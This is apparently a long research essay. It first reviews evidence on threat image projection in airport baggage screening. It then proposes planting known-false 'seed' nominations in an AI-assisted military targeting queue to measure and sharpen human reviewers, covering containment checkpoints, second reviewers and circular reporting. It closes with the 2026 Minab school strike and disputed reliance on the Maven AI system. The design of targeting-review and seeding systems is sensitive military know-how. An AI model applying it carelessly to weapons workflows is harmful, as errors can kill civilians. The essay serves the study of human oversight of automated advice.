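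The software logs a hit or a miss under the screener's name. The usual score is the hit rate, the share of test images that the screener detected. Airports often calculate it every six months. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) notes that under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

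TIP therefore shows screeners threat images more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Each of these could work without the others. For example, planted images could measure screeners' performance accurately without helping them find real bombs.

### Do planted threats help screeners find real ones?

Professional screeners find more threats when threats are common. In 2013, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments with 125 newly trained US screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of simulated bags. At most one bag in twenty held a threat in every set except the fourth. In that set, half the bags did, and the screeners learned after each answer whether they had been right. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected threats better in the fourth set and that the improvement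 carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

The carry-over is encouraging for TIP because it suggests that seeing planted threats could improve the search for real ones. But the fourth set changed both the number of threats and the feedback, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. Some of the improvement in the last set may also have come from practice. And the participants were new recruits taking a final evaluation, which gave them a strong reason to concentrate.

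Laboratory work has found a similar effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had earlier tried several remedies for missing rare targets, including pairs of searchers and forced slower answers. Only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection, but they also produced more false alarms, each of which would mean searching a bag by hand at a checkpoint.

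TIP scatters single test images through the day's work instead of showing them in bursts. Mark Becker and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In a control block of 250 displays, one in ten contained a T. The other block added 50 displays with feedback. About half the students saw these scattered throughout the block, and all 50 contained a T. The rest saw the added displays in one burst. Both versions raised the hit rate on the original 250 displays without a significant rise in false alarms. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer, on average, to decide that a display had no T.

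In a second experiment, 160 people looked for both Ts and Os. Detection of each letter improved more when it appeared more often in the planted displays. When every planted display contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve.

An eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested why. People examined about as many letters as before but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen planted most often. Planting did not correct the tendency, reported in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, to look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Correcting it should have helped people find more targets of every kind. An airport that plants mostly images of bombs might therefore make its screeners better at finding bombs but do little for their detection of knives. Real weapons share more features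 than a T and an O do, so the benefit may spread further at a checkpoint, but Becker and colleagues leave that question open.

The study also planted targets far more often than any airport does. Planted displays made up one in six of the displays the students saw, and raised the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. TIP raises the share of bags with a threat from almost zero to about 3%. At 3%, threats are still rare enough for the prevalence effect to cause many misses.

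TIP may still have an effect. Going from almost never seeing a weapon to seeing several in a shift could matter more than going from 3% to 10%, but this is hard to test in a laboratory because a person would have to search many thousands of empty displays before the first target appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives some reason to doubt that TIP helps. In that experiment, inserted catch trials, which are planted cases much like TIP's, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

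### Feedback that can teach the wrong lesson

Real threats are so rare that, without TIP, screeners would almost never learn that they had missed one. With TIP, they get a message when they miss a test image. This feedback may also make a monotonous job more engaging.

The planted displays in the letter experiments improved detection even without such messages. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues divided 81 people into two groups and gave only one group feedback on the planted displays. Across both groups, the hit rate for the letter planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the rise was statistically significant in each group. The hit rate for the letter planted less often rose only in the group with feedback. They conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback helps because people who miss a planted target would otherwise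 not know it was there.

The researchers also credit feedback with improving detection overall, since the group that received it had a higher hit rate, 75% against 68%. This explanation is doubtful. The rates cover both blocks, and neither group received feedback in the control block, yet the feedback group's advantage was not significantly larger in the planted block. That group may have contained better searchers, although those who did the planted block first could have carried some benefit into the control block.

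In other tasks, feedback made matters worse. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether skin lesions were cancerous. With full feedback, they were more reluctant to report cancer, and missed more of it, when 20% of the images showed cancer than when 50% did. Such effects persisted into the next block of trials. *When experience does not promote expertise* advises against using feedback to help security staff detect rare fake identity documents, because feedback changed how readily people judged a document to be fake when genuine and fake documents were unequally common. A person who hears "correct" after accepting each of 50 genuine documents learns that accepting is nearly always right.

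TIP avoids most of this problem because it shows no congratulatory message when screeners pass an innocent bag. It does show a message whenever they flag a bag that holds no test image. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may take that message to mean the bag is safe. The message means only that the software did not plant a test image, and a bag that looks suspicious for some other reason is the one most likely to contain a real bomb. None of these studies isolates the effect of feedback in a working airport.

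### How many test images a fair score needs

In one week, a screener may be shown ten test images of easily spotted guns while another is shown ten of well-hidden bombs, so their scores reflect both skill and luck. The reliability of the scores is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between those people. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all chance, to 1, when chance plays no part.

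In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger tested the reliability of individual screeners' scores by comparing each screener's results on odd and even days. Reliability was above 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough indication, for checked luggage, but 0.58 at best for cabin luggage. They recommended pooling results over long periods and using a large library of representative threats. The cabin screeners' scores were also bunched near the top, which made it hard to distinguish between screeners.

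Buser and colleagues had much more data: about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 cabin-luggage screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the two sets of scores agreed. Reliability rose with the number of images almost exactly as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

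k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table gives the number of test images each screener had to see. The last row converts the averages into numbers of bags, using the airport's rate of 2.9%.

| | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |
| Bags screened to reach the average | about 4,300 | about 7,400 | about 16,600 |

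A reliability of 0.7 is enough to divide screeners into two groups for a trial of new equipment. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, testing experts recommend at least 0.8. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners had not seen enough test images for their scores to reach that level. Chance can change a score a lot when a screener has seen few test images. A screener who detects 90% of test images in the long run will usually score between 84% and 96% over 100 of them.

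The average hit rate climbed towards 90% over the four years, so screeners' scores differed less and became less reliable. The data don't show whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Even a perfectly reliable hit rate does not show how often screeners flag harmless bags. The TIP software could not count these false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for large bottles of liquid and unpacked electronics. A screener can therefore raise the hit rate just by flagging more bags, and signal detection theory can be used to estimate by how much. Buser reports that in X-ray searches the bell curve for harmless bags is about 0.6 times as wide as the one for bags with threats. With those widths, a screener who flags 2% of harmless bags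 and finds 65% of threats could find 80% by flagging 10% of harmless bags, without getting any better at telling the two apart. This would mean 80 more hand searches per 1,000 harmless bags.

The usual measure of ability, d′, would also be misleading here. It assumes curves of equal width, so on those figures it falls from about 2.4 to 2.1, as if the screener had become worse. Prepared images of whole bags would make it easier to correct for false alarms, because an airport can also insert bags it knows to be harmless.

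### Test images that look fake

Software that inserts threats into X-ray images of baggage at random can produce unrealistic images, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport. They judged that 17% showed a threat penetrating another object, 15% showed a threat at an implausible angle to its surroundings, and 26% showed an unlikely scenario overall, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images. Such faults were far more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%).

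If screeners spot test images by their faults, their scores will overstate their ability to find real weapons. They may even start to look for the faults instead of the weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the faults made threats easier to find by having 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, mixed with many harmless ones. Threats that appeared to penetrate other objects were no easier to find. Threats at an odd angle were easier, but they were rare enough that removing the fault would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

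This flaw alone inflates scores by about one percentage point. Unrealistic images probably inflate them further, because the researchers' model did not include implausible scenarios, such as a gun on top of a purse, which is easy to see. The researchers recommend placing threats in moderately full bags rather than among loose items, which would produce fewer visible faults and make the threats harder to find.

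### Covert tests with real weapons

Covert tests are the best available check on whether screeners with good TIP scores also find real threats. In a covert test, someone working for an airport or a government tries to carry a weapon or mock bomb through the checkpoint without the screeners' knowledge. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such tests, all with the item hidden in cabin luggage, with the TIP scores of the screeners who examined the bags.

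The screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding it. From the 79% average, that works out to roughly 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the mean and 72% for a screener one below. The TIP scores included test images from up to six months after the covert test as well as before it, so they did not strictly predict the result.

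How the tester packed the item made a much larger difference. Under the published model, a screener with an average TIP score at one of the checkpoints would find about 82% of guns in the simplest tests and about 35% in the most complex. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the airport's team regraded each test's difficulty after the result was known and might have rated missed items as harder. Even so, an airport that only retrained its lowest scorers would miss many well-hidden weapons.

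An earlier study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues summarise, was less conclusive. It found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another. A smaller sample could easily miss a real link when each screener typically has only two or three covert tests, as at the European airport.

TIP scores also overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners at the European airport detected a larger share of test images than of real items, and Buser and colleagues caution that a score of 90% does not mean that someone will find 90% of real threats. A higher score indicates a better screener, but a rise in scores since last year is much weaker evidence that the whole checkpoint has improved, because everyone's score may have risen as they became familiar with the image library.

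American covert tests had far worse results. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through US checkpoints. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* cites a finding that staff failed to stop 95% of the items. ABC News, which broke the story, reported 67 failures in 70 attempts. Two years later, a source told ABC that the failure rate in a new round of tests was around 80%.

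US checkpoints already used TIP, so it did not prevent these failures, but the figures are weak evidence of how well it works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* treats the 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, although testers can also hide items on their bodies, where screeners have to find them with a scanner or a pat-down. The American and European tests also lack a common scale of difficulty. The US government keeps its TIP scores secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the people who missed the mock weapons had been scoring well on TIP.

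### Airports with and without TIP

Research in a working airport has shown that threat image projection (TIP) scores can be reliable and that screeners with higher scores find more real items. The evidence that more frequent threats and feedback help comes almost entirely from simulations. The exception is a study in which Ken Catchpole and colleagues compared airports with and without TIP. Becker and colleagues report that detection rates rose in the airports with TIP and that screeners found the work more engaging.

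This is the most direct evidence that TIP improves detection on the job, but Becker and colleagues summarize it only briefly, without giving figures or explaining how detection was measured at the airports without TIP. If it was measured with projected images, staff who saw such images every day had an advantage. Airports that adopted TIP early may also have had better training or newer machines.

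A stronger trial would switch TIP on and off at random across checkpoints and compare how many covert test items the screeners found. It would need about 940 covert tests with TIP and 940 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the covert hit rate from 79% to 84%. The European airport would take more than six years to complete these tests at the rate of testing in Buser and colleagues' data.

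## Planting false nominations in a targeting queue

An armed force could test its reviewers much as airports test their screeners, by mixing nominations it knows to be false, called seeds, into the real queue. The reviewer would decide on each seed as on any other nomination, and software would then stop it and tell the reviewer that it was a test. Seeding would make false nominations less rare and let the force measure its reviewers' catch rate, which it otherwise has no way of knowing.

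No armed force appears to have publicly described planting false nominations in an AI targeting queue, and there seems to be no published proposal to do so, though an army that did this would have good reason to keep it secret. The nearest military precedent is sonar, where operators watch for weak, infrequent signals and usually get no feedback. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, ran four experiments on adding artificial signals and telling operators how they had performed. Civilian researchers have also proposed drills in which an organisation deliberately introduces errors into an AI system's advice to see whether its staff still follow it.

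Planting false nominations lets the army give reviewers feedback on their performance, because it knows the right answer to each one in advance. Feedback is hard to provide in any other way. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (2014), a Canadian defence report on drone crews, lists performance feedback among the effective ways to sustain attention but warns that it may be impractical in real-world use.

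### What makes a seed usable

To test whether reviewers notice that a building has changed use, the army could take an old file on a real weapons store and replace the newest image with one that shows a pharmacy sign and people queueing outside. A vehicle file could show a pickup truck with what look like rocket rails until the third image shows that they are a builder's ladders. In both cases the software's label is plausible, but anyone who opens all the images can see why it is wrong.

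A seed based on the fighter's borrowed phone would be useless, because no reviewer could spot the error on the screen. Telling reviewers they were wrong could only teach them to reject at random. To find such seeds, the army could show every seed to several experienced analysts, on the reviewer's screen and with no time limit, and ask for their reasons. It should drop any seed that most of them approve, or that they reject for a reason other than the intended cue.

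Some of the planted nominations should be valid, just as an airport can insert bags it knows to be harmless. The truck could appear once with ladders and once with rails. A reviewer who rejects both versions has not spotted the ladders and may be rejecting all trucks. The army would have to stop the valid version too, because the car park in a file that was correct in March may be empty by May.

Making seeds realistic can make them harder to contain. A careful reviewer may look up the address in another database or call the drone crew. If the seed exists only on the review screen, the lookup exposes it, and the reviewer gets credit for noticing a cue he or she may have missed. If the army plants matching records elsewhere, false information spreads to people outside the test. The least bad option is probably to show the extra records only to the reviewer under test and accept that a phone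 call will reveal the seed.

### Keeping seeds away from weapons

An error in seeding a targeting queue may lead an army to attack a false target that it planted itself, whereas an error in threat image projection leads an airport to search a harmless bag.

The software must keep track of which nominations are seeds without revealing this to the reviewer. The army could keep the list on a separate server and give seeds ordinary serial numbers. Once the reviewer has decided, a checkpoint would compare the nomination with the list and stop any seed before planners see it. But a seed missing from the list would pass as real, and a software update that dropped one field could release every seed at once. A safer checkpoint would release only nominations carrying a digital signature that the targeting software never gives to seeds. A fault would then hold back real nominations instead of releasing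 false ones. Commanders might be tempted to switch off such a checkpoint during a battle, so the system should withdraw all seeds whenever the checkpoint is down.

False coordinates could provide a second barrier. The screen would show the seed at a plausible address, while the underlying file would give a position in the open sea, which planning software should reject. This barrier would fail if someone read the address off the screen and passed it on by radio.

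For this reason the reveal message should appear as soon as the reviewer has decided. If it doesn't, a reviewer who has just approved the truck may warn a nearby patrol or ask a drone crew to follow it. Radiologists foresee a similar problem if hospitals mix scans of fictional patients with real ones. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* reports a survey of 153 radiologists, most of them academics, in which 84% said that one barrier was the confusion that would arise when a radiologist tried to call in abnormal results.

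Armies also copy nominations to shared maps. If a seed reaches one, an analyst elsewhere may treat the fake "weapons store" as evidence against the house next door, and deleting the seed later will not remove it from the analyst's notes. The system should keep undecided nominations off shared maps, or at least show seeds only on the reviewer's own copy of the map. Developers also need to exclude seeds from the data they use to retrain the software, or the next version may learn from mistaken approvals to nominate places such as pharmacies.

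### What 42 seeds would do

The effect of seeding on an ideal reviewer follows from signal detection theory. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 who regards both kinds of error as equally bad might face a queue of 1,000 nominations, 10 of them false. Adding 42 seeds brings the total to 52 false nominations in 1,042, or 5%. If the reviewer adjusts the criterion to the new mix, β falls from 99 to about 19, which is 990 valid nominations divided by 52 false ones. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 real nominations, both for this reviewer and for one who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

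| | Equal costs, no seeds | Equal costs, 42 seeds | Miss ten times as bad, no seeds | Miss ten times as bad, 42 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal catch rate | 10% | 32% | 44% | 75% |
| Real false nominations caught, out of 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Valid nominations rejected, out of 990 | 0.5 | 7 | 16 | 92 |

If a reviewer treats missing an error and rejecting a valid nomination as equally bad, seeding leads them to catch about two more real errors and reject about six more valid nominations. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, which most people would accept when a miss can kill civilians. But a reviewer who already treats a miss as ten times as bad would reject about 25 more valid nominations for each extra error caught. Seeding therefore suits reviewers who approve too readily, and could make already cautious reviewers overcautious.

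An army could try to produce the same shift without planting false nominations by telling reviewers to treat a miss as about five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, but people may not be able to follow such an instruction. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* quotes a 2010 psychophysics paper that said stricter instructions would probably be futile and recommended scattering false targets through the work instead.

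The calculation assumes that seeds change only the reviewer's willingness to reject. If seeds also prompt the reviewer to open previously skipped images, d′ rises. With equal costs, 42 seeds and a d′ of 2.5, the ideal catch rate would be 53% instead of 32%, and the reviewer would wrongly reject only about one more valid nomination. Whether seeding is worthwhile depends heavily on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that in a targeting queue.

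Forty-two seeds are too few to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true catch rate and n is the number of seeds. For a catch rate of 80%, the margin is 12 percentage points, so a reviewer who catches 80% in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 seeds. At 42 seeds per 1,000 real nominations, a reviewer who handles 100 real nominations a day would need about two months to see that many. Six such reviewers would together see them in about ten days, so an army could measure a team's catch rate much sooner than any one member's.

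The more seeds reviewers approve, the more the checkpoint has to stop. At a catch rate of 32%, reviewers approve about 29 of every 42 seeds. Ten reviewers each handling 100 real nominations a day would approve more than 10,000 seeds in a year. If the checkpoint let through one in 10,000, about one a year would reach the planners, while the equal-cost calculation implies that the same reviewers would catch about 800 more false nominations that weren't planted. On those figures, seeding prevents far more errors than it causes. But the 800 is a theoretical estimate, and a fault that released many seeds at once would make the comparison much less favorable to seeding.

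### Training people with a machine's failures

Laboratory experiments support the idea that people check a machine more carefully after seeing it make errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while doing two other small tasks. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which students could verify by clicking on gauges. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave everyone 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

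Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen a failure. In the longer sessions, students with an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others. They kept this up for two hours, even as their trust in the aid gradually recovered. This suggests that seeding might keep reviewers checking without making them permanently suspicious of the software. But two hours is much less than a month on a targeting desk, and only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis.

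Five of those 11 had looked at every reading that exposed the error, but four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An army that logged only which images its reviewers opened would record such people as diligent. A planted false nomination would expose the problem because it tests the reviewer's decision.

The benefit may not extend to other kinds of error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they excluded. Some students trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, while the rest only heard that failures could happen. At the first missed alarm in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced such failures overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But when the aid later gave a false diagnosis, 74% of all students accepted it, with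 little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, training with false diagnoses made students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

Planted nominations are false recommendations, like the false diagnoses, so they should help prevent errors of commission, such as approving the pharmacy. They may do little when the software fails to warn of a school nearby. To cover that case, the army would need to plant nominations with the usual warning missing. The students who had only heard about failures also improved sharply after the first missed alarm, and only 22% overlooked the fault at the next one. Reviewers may therefore learn as much from noticing one failure as from a training session.

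*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two spacecraft experiments suggest that exposure to failures can reduce it, but neither tested people who had worked with an aid for months.

### Evidence from fake phishing emails

The largest trials of planted errors in real work involve phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of these emails. Anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs.

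In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. They randomly assigned staff to see one of four kinds of training page after clicking, or, in the control group, only an error message. The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis also found training ineffective among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm.

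Mandatory training may work better. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent monthly test emails to more than 1,300 people in 20 companies and required those who fell for one to finish a short course before resuming work. The share of emails that fooled their recipients halved within six months. But the rule applied to everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also varied in difficulty, with one template fooling 36% of its recipients and two fooling nobody, and an apparent improvement can come from sending easier emails.

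Among the health workers who received no training, the failure rate varied with the email, from under 2% for one about a password to 31% for one about holiday policy. An army comparing its reviewers' catch rates in March and April would have to use seeds of equal difficulty in both months, or it could mistake easier seeds for better reviewing.

These trials are more informative about the reveal message than about seeding. Everyone in Ho and colleagues' control group also received the fake emails, and Tóth and colleagues had no group without them, so neither study measured the effect of sending them. Phishing tests also arrive only about once a month, and an employee can leave the email unopened, whereas a reviewer in the seeded queue would see about four seeds a day and have to decide on each. Still, the small effect of the training pages is a reason not to expect much from a paragraph of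 advice after each missed seed.

### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds instead of the errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that an odd angle made some planted weapons easier to spot in airport screening. A planted targeting file can contain other clues, such as a serial number out of sequence or footage from a drone that was not flying that day. The army could test for these by giving analysts the files without the images and asking which are seeds. If the analysts do better than chance, reviewers could be using the same clues. The most convincing seeds would be actual false nominations discovered after approval, although there may be few of them and reviewers may remember some.

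Reviewers may also stop trusting valid nominations. The table suggests that they will reject more of them. The spacecraft experiments do not show whether extra checking has this effect, because Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. The reveal message could help by making clear that testers, not the software, produced the error. But a reviewer who knows this may conclude that the software is still nearly perfect, and relax. Telling reviewers the software's estimated real error rate along with their scores would help them judge how much to trust it.

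Reviewers may also improve only at finding the kinds of error that the army plants. This is the hardest objection to answer, because Bahner and colleagues' results support it, as do the letter-search experiments, in which planting one letter did not help people find another. An army can vary its seeds and add new kinds as investigations uncover new errors, but it cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of. A high score on familiar seeds could give commanders false confidence that reviewers will catch other errors.

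Seeds can be a problem because they are harmless. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university staff. People who clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when successive emails used similar tricks. Making a mistake without consequences may have emboldened people.

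In a queue with 42 seeds and 10 real false nominations, nearly all the wrong approvals that reviewers heard about would be harmless. Reviewers could come to rely on the checkpoint to catch their mistakes, even though it stops only seeds. The wording of the reveal message may matter. Hydari and colleagues found that the increase in clicking largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious emails. After a wrong approval, a message could show the people queueing outside the pharmacy and state that no later check would have stopped a similar real nomination.

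Reviewers might also resent the tests. In the radiology survey, 31% of respondents thought fictional patients were a good way to monitor performance and 44% disagreed. The most common concern was time away from clinical work (89%), but 67% cited fear of disciplinary action and 63% cited the distraction of constantly wondering which cases were real. Only about 10% of those invited replied, so the survey may not represent the profession. Even so, 97% of respondents said the radiologist should receive feedback, and 57% said a radiology supervisor should. An army could reduce the fear of punishment by using early results to assess teams rather than individual reviewers, who would each have seen too few seeds for a reliable assessment anyway.

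### Live seeding or exercises only

An army could keep planted nominations out of real operations by using them only in exercises, on computers with no connection to operational systems. Trainers could then include as many as they liked and discuss each one at length. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend that armed forces examine and qualify the operators of AI decision-support systems and regularly certify whole units. They do not propose planting false nominations, but these would fit easily into both kinds of test. The spacecraft experiments also suggest that encountering failures in practice sessions affects later work, at least on the same day.

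Exercises are much worse at showing how people review real nominations. Reviewers know they are being tested, and an exercise usually has to contain many errors to be worth the time. If a quarter of the nominations were false, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs both kinds of error equally would catch 67% of the false ones, but only 10% in a live queue where one in a hundred was false. A commander who used the exercise score to predict live performance would greatly overestimate it, even if everyone tried equally hard both times.

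Exercises also do not change the live queue. Any effect that depends on false nominations being more common would probably fade once reviewers returned to a long run of valid ones, though nobody knows how quickly. Live seeding could maintain the effect, but only while it continued.

It makes sense to start with exercises, which would also show whether the seeds are realistic and whether the checkpoint stops them. Before going live, an army could have two teams review copies of the same real queue, with only one team's decisions counting. Neither team would know which one that was, so both would have reason to take every nomination seriously. The army would plant seeds only in the disconnected team's copy, so no approved seed could pass through the software to a weapon. This would double the number of reviewers needed, and staff would still have to stop the disconnected team from passing on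 a seed by phone. But a few weeks of it would give the first realistic measurement of how many false nominations reviewers catch.

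## Requiring independent corroboration and second reviewers

An army can also require more than one check of each nomination. "Double-checking" can mean three measures. A second source is information that the software did not use, such as a new satellite image or an informant's report. A second reviewer is another person who examines the same nomination. A first judgement is an assessment that the reviewer records before seeing the software's answer.

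These measures catch different errors. In the example of the house nominated as a weapons store, an informant might know that the fighter gave his phone to a cousin. A second reviewer would see the same vans and phone data as the first, so might spot a clinic sign that the first overlooked but could not learn that the cousin had the phone. Requiring a first judgement would make the reviewer look at the vans before reading the words "weapons store".

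### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of false nominations. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same nominations, more will get through. The share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, they miss 20%, and the second check achieves nothing.

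A second check also causes more valid nominations to be rejected. In the table, each check is assumed to wrongly reject 5% of them, with the same correlation, and a rejection by either check is final. The last row uses signal detection theory to show the result if the army kept one reviewer and made that person suspicious enough to miss as few false nominations as two checks would.

| | One check | Two checks, correlation 0.5 | Two independent checks |
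|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations missed | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Valid nominations rejected | 5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Valid nominations rejected by one stricter reviewer who misses equally few | 5% | 9.5% | 23% |

A single reviewer strict enough to match two independent checks would reject nearly a quarter of all valid nominations. Two correlated checks are only slightly better than one stricter reviewer and take twice the work.

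Two conscientious reviewers can easily make errors with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose one false nomination in nine looks flawless on the screen, like the one based on the borrowed phone, so both reviewers miss it, and each independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of false nominations, and both miss the same 12%. A third reviewer would reduce that only to about 11%, and a hundred more would barely change it, because only new information can expose the remaining errors.

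### When two sources are one

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when a single piece of information reaches them by several routes and so appears to be independently confirmed. An analyst might find a building marked as a weapons store in the target database, on a digital map and in a written summary. If the map and the summary were both copied from the database, the analyst has only one source.

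Counting sources offers little protection. Even the Israeli army's reported pre-war rule requiring two pieces of human intelligence for each Lavender prediction would fail if both informants had heard the same rumour. A better rule would require the reviewer to trace each item to the sensor or person that produced it and to establish when it was produced.

Software that merges many feeds can make this tracing harder. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, imagery, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A person looking at it may not know whether two matching entries came from two observations or one.

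### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it.

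The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had drawn up the coordinates using data from the Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the building as military. Satellite images reviewed by the newspaper show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. The building had also gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

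The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that a US government analyst flagged the changes in 2019, using a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

CNN's sources said that senior commanders had also bypassed more general database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were part of the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

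The deaths and the building's visible conversion into a school are well established. The evidence for US responsibility is also strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. But the accounts of what happened inside the military, including the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings, come from unnamed sources. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

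The coverage is itself an example of circular reporting. The New Arab and Common Dreams both published the story of the bypassed warnings in July, but they took it from CNN, so the three reports count as one source. Sources also disagree about what the military thought it was hitting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* article in which one person said the building was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

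AI's part in the strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the error to human analysts and says the compound had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators counted overreliance on AI among several causes. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates the findings. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

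Both accounts could be true. The software may have had nothing to do with the original mistake, and some of the staff may still have relied on it for a check it did not perform. That would be an error of omission, because they would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the target was sound. The reports do not show how many people made this assumption, or whether they would otherwise have checked the site themselves.

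### Which check would have caught the error

A second source independent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would very probably have revealed the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a current satellite image would have shown the playground and that the school had been online for years. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

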